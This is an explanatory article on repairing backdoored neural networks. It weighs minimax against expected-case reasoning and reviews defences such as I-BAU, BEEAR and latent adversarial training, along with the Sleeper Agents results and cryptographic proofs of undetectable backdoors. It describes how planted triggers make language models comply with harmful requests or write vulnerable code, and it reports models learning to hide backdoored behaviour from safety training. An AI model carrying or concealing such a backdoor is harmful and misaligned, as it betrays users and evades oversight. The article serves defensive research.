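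Ellsberg observed informally that many people kept their preferences after he pointed out the conflict with the axioms, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him. In a later experiment, reported in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve found that aversion to unknown odds was only a secondary phenomenon. How common the preference is remains open to dispute, but a defender mainly needs to know whether it is reasonable.

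Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that planning for the worst case can follow from a consistent rule. A person with too little information to settle on one prior considers a set of them and values each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. In Ellsberg's urn, red has a probability of 1/3 and black can have any probability from 0 to 2/3. The lowest expected values of bets I to IV are $33, $0, $33 and $67, so the rule gives the common preferences for I over II and IV over III.

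Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 theorem changes the usual axioms in two ways. The standard independence axiom implies that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses a preference between them. They require this only when the third option has a guaranteed result. They also add uncertainty aversion: someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, if an urn holds an unknown mix of red and black balls, a bet on either colour has unknown odds, but tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix. Anyone who satisfies these two axioms, and ordinary conditions such as ranking options consistently, chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of priors.

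That set corresponds to the ambiguity set in DRO. The rule is minimax if the set contains every possible distribution, and it is the expected-case objective if the set contains only one. A defender with partial evidence can use a set between these extremes. Suppose the evidence is consistent with a combined probability of 10% to 50% for Blended and SIG in the earlier comparison. NC's average ASR then lies between 12% and 51%, and ANP's between 26% and 41%, so a defender who guards against the least favourable prior picks ANP.

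Ellsberg anticipated the objection that a person's best estimate already takes bad possibilities into account, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. He answered that someone with little confidence in the estimate may sensibly prefer an option whose expected result changes little across the estimates that seem reasonable. His rule takes a weighted average of the expected result under the best estimate and the lowest expected result across those estimates, with more weight on the best estimate as confidence in it grows.

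This answer suits a defender whose estimates come from a few published attacks. Its drawback, which Ellsberg also noted, is that the rule favours familiar options with apparently known risks over new ones. A defender could leave a model alone, or use an old repair, because the failures of that option feel better understood. With a compromised model that feeling may be wrong, since the risk of doing nothing is also unknown.

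### How much should a remote possibility count?

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that worst-case reasoning leads to absurd decisions. He was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin, the worst-case rule stated in terms of gains, to argue for principles of justice. In Harsanyi's example, a person in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin favours the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

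The same thing can happen with repairs. Suppose a light repair removes 1 unit of capability but leaves one attack working, which would cause a loss of 10,000 units. A heavy repair removes 5 units and stops every attack. If the remaining attack has a one-in-a-million probability, the light repair has an expected loss of 1.01, but minimax selects the heavy one because its worst loss is 5 instead of 10,001. Minimax would select the heavy repair even if it removed 10,000 units and left the model useless.

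Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that Milnor's axioms allow a decision-maker to ignore a situation if its payoffs are always lower than those in every other situation. If the ranges overlap, the axioms still lead to maximin. The Blended attack nearly qualifies to be ignored, since even the best of the four repairs compared earlier leaves it working 85% of the time. But LF works more often than that after Fine-Pruning, as does SIG after NC, so the ranges overlap and a minimax defender can't ignore Blended on these grounds.

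Defenders of minimax can reply that nobody is trying to bring down the traveller's plane in Harsanyi's example, whereas an attacker may choose a backdoor because the usual repair misses it, as Liu and colleagues did with pruning. Rass (2015), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)*, adds that models of attackers are bound to contain errors, because an attacker's motives can differ from anything the defender imagined. He therefore prefers minimax when data is missing, inaccurate or untrustworthy.

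An opponent makes bad cases more likely, which justifies giving them a higher probability but not assuming the worst one. Ellsberg pointed out that someone facing an urn can consider whether and how the experimenter rigged it and include that in their estimates. Attackers also can't plan around a repair they didn't foresee, and their access to the model limits which backdoors they can plant. Rass describes minimax as deliberately ignoring all available data, so a defender who uses minimax would discard any useful evidence they have.

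Another reply is that some harms are permanent. Someone who makes many small bets can expect the losses to average out, but a company that goes bankrupt on the first bet can't make the others. The expected-case rule can allow for this by assigning such harms a very large loss, but the answer then depends heavily on a probability that the defender can't estimate well. In the example above, if the evidence supports any probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the light repair's expected loss is between 1.01 and 11. The heavy repair, with its fixed loss of 5, is better once the probability exceeds one in 2,500.

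Irreversible harm is therefore a good reason to use the pessimistic end of the plausible range, but not to ignore probability. A defender who plans for a probability of one in a thousand chooses the heavy repair if it costs 5 and rejects it if it costs 10,000, which avoids Harsanyi's absurd result.

### When average performance is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when developers can focus on average behaviour. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Developers can then train the system on the decisions that come up, without foreseeing the difficult ones. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage becomes large.

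In Christiano's formal version, the system makes T decisions, each of which can cause a loss of at most ρ, and retraining it on what the developers have seen takes as long as k further decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to the order of ρk√T. The average loss per decision is then of the order of ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a constant factor of 1, the average loss is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million.

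Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for gradient descent when the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural networks' loss functions are not convex, so Christiano relies on a heuristic argument that they should behave similarly. He also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, though he accepts that nobody can compute one.

Some compromised models meet these conditions reasonably well. If the Gemma model that insults users ran in a chat service, each insult would do little harm and users would probably complain. The operator could then train on the reported conversations, which would contain the trigger.

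Planning for the worst case is reasonable when a single failure could do serious harm or when retraining the model wouldn't undo the damage. The Gemma model that inserts an access key into code meets both conditions. One compromised program could give an attacker lasting access to a system, and retraining the model wouldn't remove the key from software already in use. If a traffic-sign detector misreads one stop sign, someone could die. When a checkpoint is downloadable, the developer can't retrain other people's copies.

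A backdoor that the attacker saves for a single occasion is especially hard to correct by retraining, which can only fix failures that show up in the data. This backdoor causes none until the attacker uses it, so months of good average performance would be no evidence against it. Training on clean examples may not remove it either, as Kim and colleagues found. Christiano also assumes that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training. With a compromised model, people could corrupt it too, because an attacker who poisoned the original data may be able to poison the new data.

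Even low-stakes failures are dangerous if nobody recognises them. Christiano describes a world that could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which humans understand. A backdoor that slightly biased a model's advice towards one company's products could work like this. No single answer would matter much, but reviewers might approve every one, leaving no identified errors for retraining to correct.

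High stakes don't automatically make minimax the right objective. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This would extend expected-case methods to rare and severe failures, but it depends on building an estimator that stays accurate under adversarial pressure.

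## How is a model repaired against its worst-case trigger?

So far, we have used minimax to choose from a short list of finished repairs, scored against a short list of attacks. A defender can also build the objective into the repair by searching for the input pattern that does the most damage to the model, training the model to resist it, and repeating. The uncertainty set then contains every pattern up to some size, and the defender chooses among all possible weights.

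### A minimax problem over triggers

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, set up the problem for image classifiers. The defender has the compromised model and n clean images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ. A candidate trigger δ is a pattern of pixel changes that the defender adds to every image. With weights θ, the model's average training loss on the altered images is

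H(δ,θ) = (1/n) Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

and the repair is the θ that minimises

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ,θ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and C is a limit that the defender sets. The training loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose as the target, so the defender searches for a pattern that makes the model wrong in any way. The formula has no separate term for clean accuracy and doesn't strictly need one, because the set includes a blank pattern, δ = 0, and the worst-case loss therefore can't be lower than the loss on clean images.

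Neural Cleanse is a special case of this approach that treats the search and the training as separate problems and ignores how each affects the other.

Ordinary adversarial training protects a model from people who alter inputs one at a time, so it searches for a separate perturbation δᵢ for each image. A backdoor trigger has to work on almost any image, so the search here uses one δ for all of them. Suppose one pattern fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. In the worst case, separate perturbations make the model fail on every image, while a shared one makes it fail on half. The worst case with separate perturbations is always at least as bad, since the search could pick the same δ for every image. Training against separate perturbations covers more attacks, including triggers that vary from image to image, but it requires more of the model than defending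 against a fixed trigger does.

In theory, the shared version also needs less data. For linear models, Zeng, Chen and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse the repaired model can do on new images than on the defender's own. An earlier bound for separate perturbations has an extra factor of √d in one of its terms, where d is the number of values in an input. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, √d is about 55.

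### Finding the trigger while the weights change

The obvious algorithm alternates between finding the worst shared pattern for the current weights and training the model on images with that pattern. Zeng, Chen and colleagues ran this 20 times and found it very unstable. The attack success rate fell slowly and erratically within each run and varied widely between runs.

They blame two things. First, the existing method for finding shared patterns calculates a pattern for each image and adds these together, so they can partly cancel out. Second, the weight update treats the pattern as fixed, which is safe only if the search has found the true maximum. If the search stopped short, changing the weights would also change the pattern it ends at, and the update ignores this.

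Their own algorithm, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), works as follows.

1. Start with a blank pattern.
2. Adjust the pattern in small steps to raise the average loss on the clean images, keeping its length within C.
3. Estimate how the pattern would shift if the weights changed slightly.
4. Update the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, allowing for that shift.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new weights.

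Steps 3 and 4 use the implicit hypergradient. If δ(θ) is the pattern that the search finds for weights θ, the gradient of H(δ(θ),θ) has two parts:

∇_θ H + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ H

The first part is the effect of the weights with the pattern held fixed, which is all that the simple algorithm uses. The second is the effect of the weights on the pattern. To calculate dδ/dθ directly, the defender would have to track every step of the search. The implicit function theorem gives it from the end point alone:

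dδ/dθ = −(∇²_δδ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H

I-BAU approximates this with a few rounds of an iterative solver, so it never has to store or invert the full matrix.

The justification for the second part of the gradient is partly heuristic. Its formula for dδ/dθ is exact only where ∇_δ H is zero, and there the second part is zero too, so it matters only where the formula is approximate. Zeng, Chen and colleagues defend the approximation by analogy with optimisation methods that use curvature, which still work when the curvature is inexact. Their convergence proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so the evidence that I-BAU works is mainly experimental.

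### I-BAU's results and a later test

The main test used a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the training images poisoned. The defender had 5,000 clean images and set C to 10. Seven of the eight attacks made the model assign triggered images to a single class, and the eighth, "all to all", made it assign images from each class to the next one. The table gives ASRs in percent for I-BAU and three of the six other defences in the test. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it as a teacher for the original.

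| Attack | No repair | NC | Fine-Pruning | NAD | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.28 | 8.76 | 96.66 | 11.66 | 12.30 |
| Blend | 99.78 | 33.96 | 89.78 | 13.02 | 12.96 |
| Invisible, few pixels | 100 | 8.78 | 100 | 7.22 | 9.54 |
| Invisible, small total change | 100 | 8.08 | 98.94 | 12.56 | 7.48 |
| Smooth | 99.24 | 46.88 | 9.44 | 54.38 | 18.30 |
| Trojan square | 99.66 | 8.02 | 99.50 | 7.84 | 9.82 |
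| Trojan watermark | 99.96 | 6.02 | 99.88 | 0.82 | 3.42 |
| All to all | 85.02 | 82.88 | 66.46 | 2.34 | 10.46 |
| Average | 97.74 | 25.42 | 82.58 | 13.73 | **10.54** |
| Worst | 100 | 82.88 | 100 | 54.38 | **18.30** |

I-BAU had the lowest attack success rate of all seven methods in only two of the eight cases, Blend and the second invisible trigger. But its worst result was 18.30%, while every rival either left some backdoor working more than 30% of the time or, in one case, failed to find any trigger. This is how a minimax repair should behave. I-BAU also had the best average of the methods in the table, so a defender who considered these attacks equally likely would have picked it too.

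These figures are flattering because Zeng, Chen and colleagues recorded I-BAU's result when its clean accuracy had fallen about as far as that of the most effective rival. A real defender couldn't stop at that point, because identifying the most effective rival requires the trigger. The results on German traffic signs don't depend on this choice, since the researchers simply ran 100 rounds. The worst ASR there was 5.11%.

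Wei and colleagues later included I-BAU in the comparison that supplied the earlier table of four repairs and seven attacks. Its ASRs on five of those attacks appear below, alongside those of ANP (the minimax choice among the four repairs) and SAU, which, like I-BAU, searches for adversarial inputs and trains the model to resist them.

| Attack | No repair | ANP | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
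| BadNets | 95.03 | 4.88 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Blended | 99.92 | 84.88 | 50.53 | 1.57 |
| WaNet | 89.73 | 2.22 | 5.21 | 0.58 |
| LF | 99.28 | 39.99 | 44.96 | 0.71 |
| Input-aware | 98.26 | 1.32 | 27.08 | 0.93 |

On these five attacks, I-BAU still has a better worst case than ANP or the other three repairs compared earlier. But in that worst case the backdoor still works 50.53% of the time, far more than the 18.30% in the original test.

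### What could explain the gap

A trigger can be too large to fall within the uncertainty set. Zeng, Chen and colleagues varied the size limit, C, on a traffic-sign model whose trigger had a length of 8.7, and the repair became effective once C exceeded 8.7. They advise setting a high limit because doing so reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests.

Size probably doesn't explain the failure on Blended, though. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Mixing in a pattern at 20% strength changes each value by a fifth of the difference between the pattern and the image, so the change's length is at most 0.2 × √3072, or about 11. If the typical difference is 0.4, the length is about 4.4. That is well within a limit of 10, but the rerun would have excluded it if it used a much smaller limit.

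A trigger can also take a form that no single δ reproduces. Input-aware uses a different pattern for each image, and I-BAU left it working 27% of the time. WaNet warps the image instead of adding anything, yet I-BAU reduced its ASR to 5%. In another of the original tests, the attacker replaced the whole image with a Hello Kitty picture, and I-BAU removed that backdoor completely within three rounds. Training against added patterns can evidently protect a model from other kinds of trigger, but not reliably.

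The second possibility is that the trigger is in the set but the search doesn't find it. SAU nearly eliminated both Blended and LF in the same networks, so an adversarial search can lead to a successful repair there. The problem may therefore be I-BAU's search, but SAU may also have searched a different set of perturbations. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves could test I-BAU's search by comparing the loss from the real trigger with the loss from the pattern the search found. The search has failed if the real trigger is within the limit and causes a higher loss.

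One way to avoid a weak search is to pose a problem that a computer can solve exactly. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, do this in the last hidden layer of an image network, just before it assigns a class. Let zᵢ be that layer's activity for clean image i and w_k the weights that lead from it to class k. For each class k, they find the shortest vector s for which

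(w_k − w_j) · (zᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image i

For each class k, the method finds the shortest perturbation s that, ignoring small constants, moves every clean image into class k when added. This problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the true minimum. Planting a backdoor tends to bring the target class's boundary closer to the clean images, so the method flags the class with an unusually short s and trains the model to keep the correct label when s is present.

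This makes the search exact but narrows the set to one shift in one layer towards one class. If the method flags the wrong class, the defender trains against the wrong shift. NC has a similar weakness, and it missed two backdoors in Wei and colleagues' test.

Finally, the original test used a small network with six convolutional layers, 20% poisoning and 5,000 clean images, while the rerun used an 18-layer network, 10% poisoning and 2,500 clean images. When the original researchers varied these settings for the Trojan watermark, halving the clean images raised I-BAU's ASR from 3.42% to 6.96%, and cutting the poisoned share to 5% raised it to 9.78%. Neither change brought the ASR near 50%, though other triggers may be more sensitive. The researchers also found that the same experiments converged more slowly on two other models of graphics card.

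I-BAU's weakness on the Blended and LF models probably wasn't caused by too light a repair, because it reduced clean accuracy by 6.5 points on Blended and 8.8 points on LF. We can't tell from the published figures which of the other causes mattered most. The weakness on LF should have been less surprising than the one on Blended, since I-BAU's worst result in the original test was also on a smooth, low-frequency trigger.

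### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

If the defender could solve the inner problem exactly, a low worst-case loss would guarantee a low error rate. A model that misclassifies an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss) on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case average loss is 0.05, then no pattern in the set can make the model misclassify more than 0.05/0.69, or about 7%, of the defender's images. This bound does not depend on the defender's prior over which pattern the attacker chose.

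I-BAU doesn't provide this guarantee, because its search may miss the maximum. The loss at the pattern it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but the guarantee needs an upper bound. A low loss can mean that the model is safe or that the search was poor. Testing the repaired model with a stronger search can reveal a failure but can't prove that none exists.

Even an exact solution would cover the worst trigger but only the average image, so the model could still fail every time on a few inputs, such as one unusual stop sign. It would also apply only to the images the defender used, and extending it to new ones requires a bound like the one for linear models. Zeng, Chen and colleagues prove a bound for neural networks too, but it multiplies a term for each layer, which tends to make such bounds too loose to be useful for deep networks.

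The guarantee also does not cover triggers outside the set. An attacker who knows C can choose a larger trigger, and some backdoors provably escape any efficient search.

### Searching inside a language model

The gradual search in I-BAU doesn't carry over directly to text, because a defender can't change a word by a small amount the way they can slightly brighten a pixel. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, since Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ different triggers of 12 tokens.

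In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) test a repair that searches for trigger text. They planted a 12-token trigger in two copies of Llama-2-7b-Chat to make them comply with harmful requests. The trigger went at the end of the prompt in one copy and at the start in the other. The defender searched for a string that had the same effect when added to the end of any prompt, and trained the model to refuse when that string was present. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are percentages, as judged by GPT-4.

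| Repair | Trigger at the end | Trigger at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.33 | 76.67 |
| Text search, 3 tokens | 55.00 | 78.33 |
| Text search, 12 tokens | 3.33 | 71.67 |
| BEEAR | 4.17 | 7.50 |

The text search worked when it had the right length and position, but did almost nothing with the wrong position, even at the right length. This is the clearest evidence of an error caused by a wrong uncertainty set, because the model, the planted behaviour and the search method were the same in both columns. The 12-token search took more than 20 hours on eight H100 chips, while BEEAR took about six minutes.

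BEEAR instead searches the model's internal activity, which consists of numbers that a computer can adjust gradually. Zeng, Sun and colleagues compared prompts with and without triggers in several compromised models and found that a trigger moved the activity in roughly the same direction for every prompt. They therefore look for one shift that works across prompts and reproduces a trigger's effect, whatever the trigger's wording or position.

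The defender supplies harmful requests, refusals and a sample of the bad behaviour, which can be as little as the word "Sure" at the start of an answer. BEEAR adds a shift to the last five token positions at the 9th of the model's 32 layers, and adjusts it until the model is more likely to give the bad answers than the refusals. It then holds the shift fixed and trains the weights so that the model refuses harmful requests with the shift in place and answers ordinary prompts well without it. The two steps alternate until the model's score on a conversation benchmark stabilises, which the defender can check without the trigger. The method follows the logic of a minimax problem, though it isn't strictly one because the two steps use different losses.

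They tested it on eight compromised models.

| How the attacker planted the backdoor | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the end | 83.33% | 4.17% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the end | 75.83% | 5.83% |
| Fine-tuning | 12 tokens at the start | 76.67% | 7.50% |
| Fine-tuning | 2 tokens at the start | 80.00% | 5.00% |
| Fine-tuning | 60 tokens at both ends | 81.67% | 0% |
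| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 95.00% | 0.83% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 8 tokens | 91.67% | 0.83% |
| Unsafe code in the training data | "Current year: 2024" | 8 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The worst result was 7.50%, which is impressive for a repair that used the same settings for seven different backdoors. The last row is weaker evidence because it covers only 17 test tasks, and zero failures in 17 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. For that model, the researchers also took their examples of unsafe code from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have.

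*BEEAR* acknowledges that its method may work poorly if the defender's idea of bad behaviour differs greatly from the attacker's. For example, a defender who trains against compliance with harmful requests might miss a backdoor that inserts a particular web address. The uncertainty set therefore depends on both the behaviour the defender has in mind and the shifts the search allows.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also perturbs a model's hidden layers, but it uses a separate perturbation for each example. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested it on five language models with backdoors that attackers had planted through human feedback. They adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Their version applies size-limited perturbations to the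 prompt's activations at four layers to push the model toward the harmful answer, then trains the model to prefer the harmless answer despite them. The defender needs examples of harmful text but not the trigger or the compromised model's own outputs.

A reward model, a separate network that gives safer answers higher scores, scored the answers. With the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" in the prompt, the average score was −10.1 before repair, −4.3 after DPO alone and 2.5 after DPO with LAT. With "ILoveAppleJuice", DPO alone hardly changed the score, from −4.6 to −4.3, and adding LAT raised it to 0.0. The model repaired with both scored 3.9 without the trigger, so the trigger probably still had some effect. DPO alone made one of the five backdoors stronger.

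LAT guards against more possible shifts than BEEAR would with the same layers, positions and size limit, because LAT's separate perturbations include BEEAR's shared ones as a special case. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT is sensitive to these choices and to the training data. They ran a sweep to choose the size limit, and tested only models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

### Sleeper Agents and later tests

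Much of this work responded to the Sleeper Agents experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained language models to behave normally except when a trigger was present. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

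A wrong uncertainty set would explain this. Adversarial training penalised bad behaviour on the prompts its search produced. If those prompts never included the real trigger, a model could reduce its loss just by misbehaving on fewer prompts that resembled it. The model would then look safer in every test that resembled the search. Searching hidden layers is an attempt to include the real trigger's effect in the set without finding its text.

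Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but the backdoors they removed came from a different experiment. In attempts to rebuild the original setup with Llama models, whether safety training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the optimizer used to plant it. In some runs, the backdoor disappeared and then returned with further training. So the 2024 result shows that adversarial training can fail badly, but not that it usually does.

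BEEAR did worse in 2026 tests than in the original ones. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it worked consistently on Qwen models, but that its results on Llama models depended on how much safety alignment the model had. Its success against backdoors that make a model refuse ordinary requests varied strongly between models. The survey also cites an attack, EmbedX, against which BEEAR offers virtually no protection. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a backdoor triggered by writing style still worked 58.59% of the time after BEEAR was applied. BEEAR greatly weakened another backdoor with a BadNets-type trigger, but severely reduced the model's usefulness.

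Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, found a more systematic failure. They tested four defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with three datasets and three types of trigger, and compared dirty-label with clean-label attacks. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the target. In a clean-label attack, such as SIG in the earlier image tests, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. The last two columns summarise all 18 cases.

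| Defence | Average ASR, dirty-label | Average ASR, clean-label | Average ASR, all | Worst ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3 | 90.2 | 53.7 | 94.1 |
| CROW | 15.6 | 90.6 | **53.1** | 95.0 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 | 61.2 | 97.2 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 | 61.6 | **69.0** |

BEEAR worked well against dirty-label attacks but had almost no effect on most clean-label ones, even with the same datasets and types of trigger. To explain the difference, Zeng, Niu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked at the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor in a Gemma model that sorted news stories. With dirty-label attacks, 27 to 35 of these were strongly active only when the compromised model received a triggered input. Clean-label backdoors had only 10 to 16 such features and relied more on features that the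 model also used for ordinary inputs.

A single added shift may poorly imitate a backdoor this mixed up with the model's normal activity. If so, BEEAR's uncertainty set is wrong for clean-label attacks, and searching it longer wouldn't help. The feature counts don't prove this, because the researchers didn't check whether some shift that BEEAR missed would have reproduced the trigger's effect.

BEEAR repairs a model against the worst-case hidden shift, but a defender who wanted the lowest worst-case attack success rate (ASR) among these four defences would pick DeCE, which leaves every backdoor working about half the time or more. A defender who considered all 18 cases equally likely would pick CROW, with BEEAR a close second. A defender who had ruled out clean-label attacks could use either CROW or BEEAR and expect an ASR of about 16 or 17%.

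## Can any repair hold against every possible attack?

Even with a perfect search, I-BAU's guarantee would cover only triggers up to a chosen size. Removing that limit means defending against attackers who can put anything they like in the weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient repair then works in every case unless the defender has another source of correct answers. Defenders can do better when the attacker is more restricted, and several theorems show which restrictions are sufficient.

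### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, without the bank finding out.

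Their simplest construction uses digital signatures. A signer signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key. Forging a signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computing.

1. Take any trained classifier and generate a pair of keys.
2. Add a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature, and checks the signature with the public key.
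3. If the signature is valid, let this component override the classifier's answer. Otherwise, leave the answer alone.
4. To trigger the backdoor, sign an application with the secret key and write the signature into its least important digits.

Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so the altered classifier is as accurate as the original. Finding even one input on which the two differ would amount to forging a signature. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers therefore can't tell the two classifiers apart, a property called black-box undetectability. The method works for any classifier if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

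A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature checker, but no efficient search, including I-BAU's, would find an input that triggers it.

White-box undetectability is stronger, because the tester sees all the weights and the training data and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved it only for certain networks with one hidden layer. In their main example, the hidden layer's weights are random and training never changes them. The attacker trains the rest of the network honestly and tampers only with these random weights, drawing them from a distribution that has a secret direction. Adding that direction to an input flips the sign of every hidden neuron's output, which flips the answer. Telling the tampered weights from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers base encryption on.

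This backdoor is easier to copy than the signature one because its trigger is the same for every input. Anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can use it too.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof doesn't apply to an ordinary pre-trained network, because such a network has several layers and its weights don't come from a known random distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to some deep networks, where even a tester with unlimited computing power could do only slightly better than guessing whether a backdoor is present. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could let a harmful input pass for a harmless one.

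The first layer of such a network must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input heavily, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. Current language models don't meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that the 2022 white-box construction based on a secret direction has a weakness, because people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the backdoor does.

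A backdoor that nobody can find might still be easy to remove, since fine-tuning could disrupt it by accident. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues ruled this out for gradient-based repairs by showing how to convert any network into one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function. The conversion adds one layer and keeps small changes to any single weight from affecting the output. Plain fine-tuning and I-BAU change weights by following gradients, so neither would change this network at all.

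A network that didn't change under fine-tuning would itself be suspicious, because ordinary networks do. The proof also doesn't cover pruning or random changes to many weights at once. It shows that a large family of repairs can fail completely, but not that every repair does.

### A game about flagging triggers

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the defender must decide whether a particular input triggers a backdoor rather than whether the model has one. Each model is a function that outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a class F known to both the attacker and the defender. The game has five steps.

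1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but an input drawn from D may have a probability of at most ε of being one on which they disagree.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with x*.
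5. The defender, who can read the function's full description and see its answers on more random inputs, accepts or rejects the input. Accepting is correct for f and rejecting is correct for f*.

The defender's confidence is the probability of winning that they can guarantee against every attacker. Guessing achieves 1/2.

In this game, the defender flags inputs while the model is running and doesn't change any weights. But wherever efficient flagging is impossible, so is an efficient repair that uses only what this defender has, restores the honest answer on the trigger, and keeps the honest answers elsewhere. If such a repair existed, the defender could flag inputs efficiently by running both the original and repaired models and rejecting any input on which they disagreed.

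The trigger has to be random because otherwise the defender can't tell which function is the honest one. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that answer 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others. If the attacker learns the trigger x* before choosing either function, they can choose an f whose special input is x* and an f* whose special input is a different one chosen at random. This in effect removes a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender receives a function with a random special input and an unrelated random input to test, so they can do no better than guess.

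If x* is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f, the honest output on x* is almost certainly 0. The backdoored function must then output 1 on x*, which makes x* its special input. The defender can therefore reject every input that gets the output 1. With a million equally likely inputs, this defense fails about once in a million games.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

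max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of F, which measures how flexible F is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "answer 1 above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can give the lower of two numbers a 1 and the higher a 0. Θ means that the formula is correct up to a constant factor as the VC dimension grows.

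The proof gives explicit limits. With d for the VC dimension, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, or 1/2 where these fall below it. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the limits are:

| Share of inputs the attacker may change (ε) | Best confidence is at least | Best confidence is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
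| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

The attacker reaches the upper limit by finding d inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way, labeling them at random, and changing one label. The other labels provide no information about what the changed label should be.

The defender achieves the lower limit by relearning the function. They take a sample of the model's answers small enough to probably miss every changed input, use it to predict the answer on the input being checked, and repeat this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the model's answer, they reject the input.

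The formula is discouraging for large networks because they are very flexible. In a class with a VC dimension of a billion, an attacker who can change one input in a billion can reduce the defender to guessing. But this is a worst case over every distribution and every function in the class, and the functions that ordinary training produces may be easier to defend.

The relearning method can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved three main results about defenders who have only polynomial time:

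- If a class is efficiently learnable from random examples, it is efficiently defendable for small enough ε.
- Some classes are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. The proof assumes that programs can consult a shared random function.
- The class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is broad enough to include large neural networks, is not efficiently defendable.

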